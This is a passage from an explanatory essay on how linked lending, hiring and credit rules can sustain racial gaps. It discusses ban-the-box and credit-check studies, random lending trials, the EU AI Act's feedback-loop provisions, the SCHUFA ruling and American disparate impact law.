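A loan therefore helps the borrower on average only if π is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is two-thirds when a late payment does twice as much harm as an on-time payment does good. It falls to one-third when the harm is half as large as the good, so many more people can benefit from a loan.

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group D have a 90 percent chance of paying on time, and everyone else has a 60 percent chance. The groups' averages differ by 9 percentage points. Paying on time adds 5 points to a borrower's chance, and paying late subtracts 10 unless the table gives another figure.

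| Policy | Change in group A | Change in group D | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only to the safer people | +2.10 | +1.05 | 10.05 |
| Lend to everyone | +1.70 | +0.35 | 10.35 |
| Lend to everyone, and a late payment subtracts 2 points | +3.46 | +2.83 | 9.63 |
| Lend to everyone, and a late payment subtracts 2 points for group D only | +1.70 | +2.83 | 7.87 |

Neither cut-off narrows the gap. A lighter penalty for everyone helps both groups, but the gap still grows slightly because borrowers with better chances gain more from each loan. Only the policy aimed at group D narrows it, but a lender or government that chose borrowers by race would be practising direct discrimination.

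Zhang and Hosoi prove a general version of this result. Suppose that, at every possible cut-off for the chance of paying on time, a larger share of group A than of group D qualifies. Then the cut-off that is best for both groups cannot narrow the gap. In a corollary, they also state that no cut-off can, which is not quite right. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50 percent chance of paying on time, everyone in group D has a 30 percent chance, and the lender accepts anyone above 40 percent. Only group A gets loans, its members lose 2.5 points on average, and the gap shrinks. But this helps nobody in group D, so the main conclusion still holds. Any other cut-off that narrows the gap leaves group A worse off than the best cut-off would, and group D no better off.

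They also simulated 20 rounds of mortgage lending, using the estimated risks of people who applied in Massachusetts in 2021. When a late payment did less harm than an on-time payment did good, both groups improved so much that the choice of policy hardly mattered. When it did more harm and the policymaker could greatly reduce that harm, reducing it for everyone worked best. The rankings may be unreliable because the published scoring formula uses the absolute size of each group's change, which would count a loss as a benefit. The simulation also lets rejected people reapply in every round, and a rejection does them no harm.

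Another way to change a rule is to leave less to the judgement of the person who applies it. Reskin favours this, along with holding officials accountable for their decisions, and cites research in which automated assessment of mortgage applications reduced the racial gap. In Allegheny County, however, staff reduced a racial gap by overruling the algorithm. Reducing discretion helps if officials' judgement is more biased than the rule, so someone has to compare the two in each case.

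### When cutting a link backfires

The most obvious way to stop an employer from rejecting someone over an arrest record is to hide the record. "Ban the box" laws do this by removing the question about criminal history from job application forms. By 2016, 25 states and more than 150 jurisdictions had such laws or policies, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*.

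Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. The applicants were young men with distinctively Black or white names, and some had a felony conviction. Employers who asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without one, so the link between records and rejection that the laws tried to break was real. But at companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterward.

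Employers who could no longer see a record probably guessed from race instead. As a rough calculation, suppose they still preferred people without records by 63 percent and assumed that no white applicant had a record. To raise the gap from 7 to 43 percent, they would have to act as if about two-thirds of Black applicants had a felony conviction. About 15 percent of Black men have served time in prison, although others have convictions without a prison term. This fits Agan and Starr's interpretation that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of a real difference.

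In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the law replaced systemic discrimination with direct discrimination. Hiring law already forbids direct discrimination, but an applicant who never gets a call has little chance of proving it.

Black applicants with records may still gain. Mother Jones' *"Ban the Box" Helps Ex-Cons Find Work, but May Hurt Prospects* (2016) reports Starr's point that the overall effect on Black employment depends on how many applicants have records. For example, if employers used to call back 12 percent of Black applicants without a record and 7 percent of those with one, and now call back 9 percent of both, the average callback rate for Black applicants falls unless at least 60 percent of them have a record. The loop between unemployment and crime might weaken for former offenders even as the racial gap in hiring grows, so a reformer has to decide which matters more.

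In their policy brief *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr call ban the box counterproductive for reducing racial disparity if governments adopt it alone. They suggest combining it with stronger enforcement against discrimination, which they admit has been difficult, or with larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records.

### Credit checks and noisy interviews

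Bans on employers' credit checks can backfire for a different reason. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) estimated that recent bans reduced Black job-seekers' chance of finding work by 3 percentage points. Among Black people who did get jobs, the chance of losing them involuntarily rose by 4 points. Bartik and Nelson mainly attribute this to the methods employers used instead, such as interviews. The standard deviation of the random error in these methods was about 60 percent larger for Black applicants than for white ones.

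When an employer has only a noisy signal, every applicant looks closer to the average for their group. Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both white and Black applicants. An interview has an error of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants, and a credit report has an error of 1 for everyone. An employer who combines the signals correctly weights each in proportion to 1 divided by its squared error. The table shows the average rating this employer will give applicants whose true ability is 1.

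| What the employer sees | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Interview only | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Removing the credit report hurts the strong Black applicant more, even though the groups are equally able and the employer has no false beliefs. The employer falls back on the group average, and the harm can occur even if that average is no lower. According to the working-paper version of *Deleting a Signal*, the effect depends on how precise the deleted information was compared with the alternatives. A ban can therefore harm a group even if its members have worse credit on average.

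Other research found benefits for the people the bans were meant to help. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers' Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) estimated the bans' effects using differences in when states passed them. Among unemployed people who had recently struggled to pay their expenses, the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28 percent, and those who found jobs kept them for longer. Other job-seekers saw little change, though Friedberg and colleagues could not rule out some harm.

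*No More Credit Score*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores after bans on employer credit checks. Employers also began to ask for more education and experience, and outcomes became relatively worse for Black workers and for people under 22. These findings are compatible with Bartik and Nelson's. A ban may free some people from the trap that Corbae and Glover describe, where bad credit keeps someone out of work and unemployment keeps their credit bad. It may also deprive other Black job-seekers of a way to distinguish themselves.

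Before cutting a link, a reformer should find out what the decision-maker will use instead. Hiding a record does the least harm when there are good alternatives to it for every group. Afterwards, the reformer should watch how people with clean records fare, because they can no longer benefit from showing them.

### Adding a second route

Jain and colleagues would rather give people another way to reach opportunities. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the closer failing it comes to ruling people out entirely. Its legitimacy depends separately on how well its owner can justify it. A credit score might predict repayment well and still be too severe a bottleneck if lenders, landlords and employers all require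 a good one.

Jain and colleagues argue that severity can justify intervention even when the bottleneck is legitimate. Their argument suits loops of locally neutral rules, because a reformer does not have to show that any rule was unjustified. It also differs from Reskin's approach, which aims to weaken the whole system. Adding a second route may leave the first rule and the gap it produces unchanged, but fewer people lose everything because of that rule.

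Algorithmic pluralism, Jain and colleagues' name for this goal, requires that many kinds of people can reach opportunities they value. Adding vendors or algorithms is only a means to that. Ten employers who buy ten language models may still reject the same applicants, as the research on shared errors found. Jain and colleagues also imagine a rich society where one algorithm is the only decision-maker and applies a single standard. It gives 99 percent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 percent each year, so nobody stays excluded.

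Newcomers to credit need a second route because they usually need a score to borrow and have to borrow to get a score. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* estimates that more than 32 million American adults lack a traditional score, including over a quarter of Black and Latino adults. That share may overstate the problem for older borrowers, since Bakker and colleagues found scores for 93 percent of Black adults at age 35. People with money or connections can already start a credit history, for example by paying a deposit for a credit card or joining a relative's account.

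The article proposes that lenders offer people with no credit score a first loan on the terms they give customers with very good scores. Lenders could do this under an existing exemption in anti-discrimination law for special credit programmes, which need not mention race. Alternatively, legislators could forbid lenders to reject people for having no score. The article also proposes banning the use of credit scores in hiring, renting and insurance. Bartik and Nelson's results are a strong reason to test the hiring ban before adopting it widely.

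### Lending at random to learn

A lender can also set its software to approve, at random, a few applicants it would otherwise reject. The lender then sees whether they repay, and can correct a mistake about a whole type of applicant. This method suits the loop in which a lender learns only from people it approved.

Suppose a lender that has been rejecting people with thin credit files lends to 400 of them, chosen at random. The cost depends on how much the lender had misjudged their chance of repaying. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $3,000, the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of about 86 percent.

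- If 90 percent repay, the lender earns $150 a loan, or $60,000 in total, and finds out that it should have been lending to this group.
- If 70 percent repay, it loses $550 a loan, or $220,000 in total, and 120 people have a default on their record.

A smaller trial costs less but might not settle the question. With 100 loans and 90 repayments, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 86 percent. With 400 loans and the same repayment rate, the margin is about 3 points, which is just small enough to keep the range above 86 percent. The lender could limit the harm by making small loans, or by agreeing not to report defaults from the trial to credit bureaus.

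The terms of the random loans matter as well. If thin-file borrowers default because they pay high interest, lending to more of them at the same high rate will seem to confirm that they are risky. To detect that loop, the lender has to offer some of them the ordinary rate.

### Repairing the underlying condition

Sometimes a gap keeps coming back because of something outside the loop, even though the record is accurate and the rule is sensible. In the two-institution model with an outside source, weakening that source makes a lasting difference, while removing both gaps once does not.

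Reskin's proposals for reducing segregation are of this kind. She suggests much lower property taxes in mostly Black neighbourhoods to attract new residents, with protection for existing residents against being priced out. She would also bring in businesses, libraries, pools and evening classes. She reports no trial of this package. The finding that children's later repayment depends on the county where they grow up gives it some indirect support, but also implies that the full effect would take 20 years or more.

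A quicker fix is to reduce the harm from a single setback. Zhang and Hosoi give the example of mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. During the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, many of the borrowers who used it belonged to minority groups or had low incomes. It helped families who had lost work keep some savings and pay more urgent debts. Credit bureaus could similarly take fewer points off a score after a single late payment. The case for leniency may be stronger for renters, since one missed rent payment can lead to an eviction filing, and an eviction can damage someone's health, job prospects and chance of finding another home.

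### What the EU AI Act covers

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to prevent biased outputs from affecting the system's later inputs, or to make such feedback loops as unlikely as they can. The rule does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and some policing. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late.

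The words "continue to learn" leave a large gap in the rule. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the rule as covering systems that update themselves in use. A fixed formula that ranks districts by recent crime records does not learn, but its rankings can still affect the records it receives next. Nolte and colleagues think loops around fixed models may fall under the article's vaguer general duty of accuracy.

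Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover all crime forecasting. Software like PredPol, which ranks places, is generally outside it. So are tools that help a person assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime.

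Another prohibition comes closer to addressing harm that passes between institutions. As quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, it bans certain social scores that lead to bad treatment in "contexts that are unrelated" to where the data came from. A school that turned away a child because of a score based on police intelligence about the family might break this rule. A landlord who uses a credit score would probably argue that paying debts and paying rent are related.

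### Scores that someone else uses

Connected systems make it easy for each organization to say that another one made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score counts as such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

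The ruling therefore extends the EU rule from the bank back to the bureau. In the United States, the maker of CrimSAFE avoided liability under a different law because the landlord had made the final choice. The EU rule has exceptions, including for explicit consent, and it does not apply if the lender treats the score as only a minor factor. Because it protects individuals from automated decisions in general, it does not require anyone to measure or reduce a racial gap.

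American law on credit and background reports focuses on accuracy. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, credit bureaus and background-check companies must take reasonable steps to keep reports accurate and must investigate errors that people dispute, usually within 30 days. They must drop most negative items after seven years, though convictions can stay longer. An employer or landlord who turns someone down because of a report must tell them. The seven-year limit can interrupt a loop that runs on accurate records, but otherwise the law does little for someone whose damaging record is true.

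### The dispute over disparate impact

Disparate impact is the American doctrine best suited to challenging neutral rules, and the federal government has been abandoning it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and narrower policies on employment and education followed in 2026. Private plaintiffs can still sue because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015.

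The administration argues that the doctrine treats unequal results as evidence of wrongdoing, and that employers respond by balancing their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, which it considers discrimination. Supporters reply that an unequal result only starts a case, and an employer can win by showing that the rule is necessary. They also say that hidden intentions are hard to prove and that an algorithm has none, so a test based on intent would leave many harmful rules in place.

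The worry about racial balancing is reasonable where employers cannot easily prove that a useful test is necessary, but it is weak in a case like *Griggs*, where the remedy was to drop the diploma requirement for everyone. In a loop, the retreat matters most for rules like that requirement, which add to the gap without good reason.

European law still prohibits indirect discrimination, which means neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* explains that a practice with unequal effects must pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it, regardless of intent. But victims struggle to use the law, because an applicant who receives an automatic refusal cannot see how often the bank refuses other people in the same group.

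None of these laws fully covers a harm that no single body causes. The SCHUFA ruling comes closest, since it can hold a credit bureau responsible for a score even though the score harms someone only when a bank relies on it. The AI Act's loop rule might cover effects that return through other institutions, because its wording does not require a direct path, but its duties apply to one system at a time. Disparate impact law requires a plaintiff to connect the gap to the defendant's own policy, and American courts often excuse a policy that only passes on a gap that began elsewhere. Reskin's single agency could at least examine the police, the employer, the credit bureau and the landlord together. To break a loop of justified rules, it would also need the power to make institutions that had broken no law change their practices, or the money to pay them to do so.
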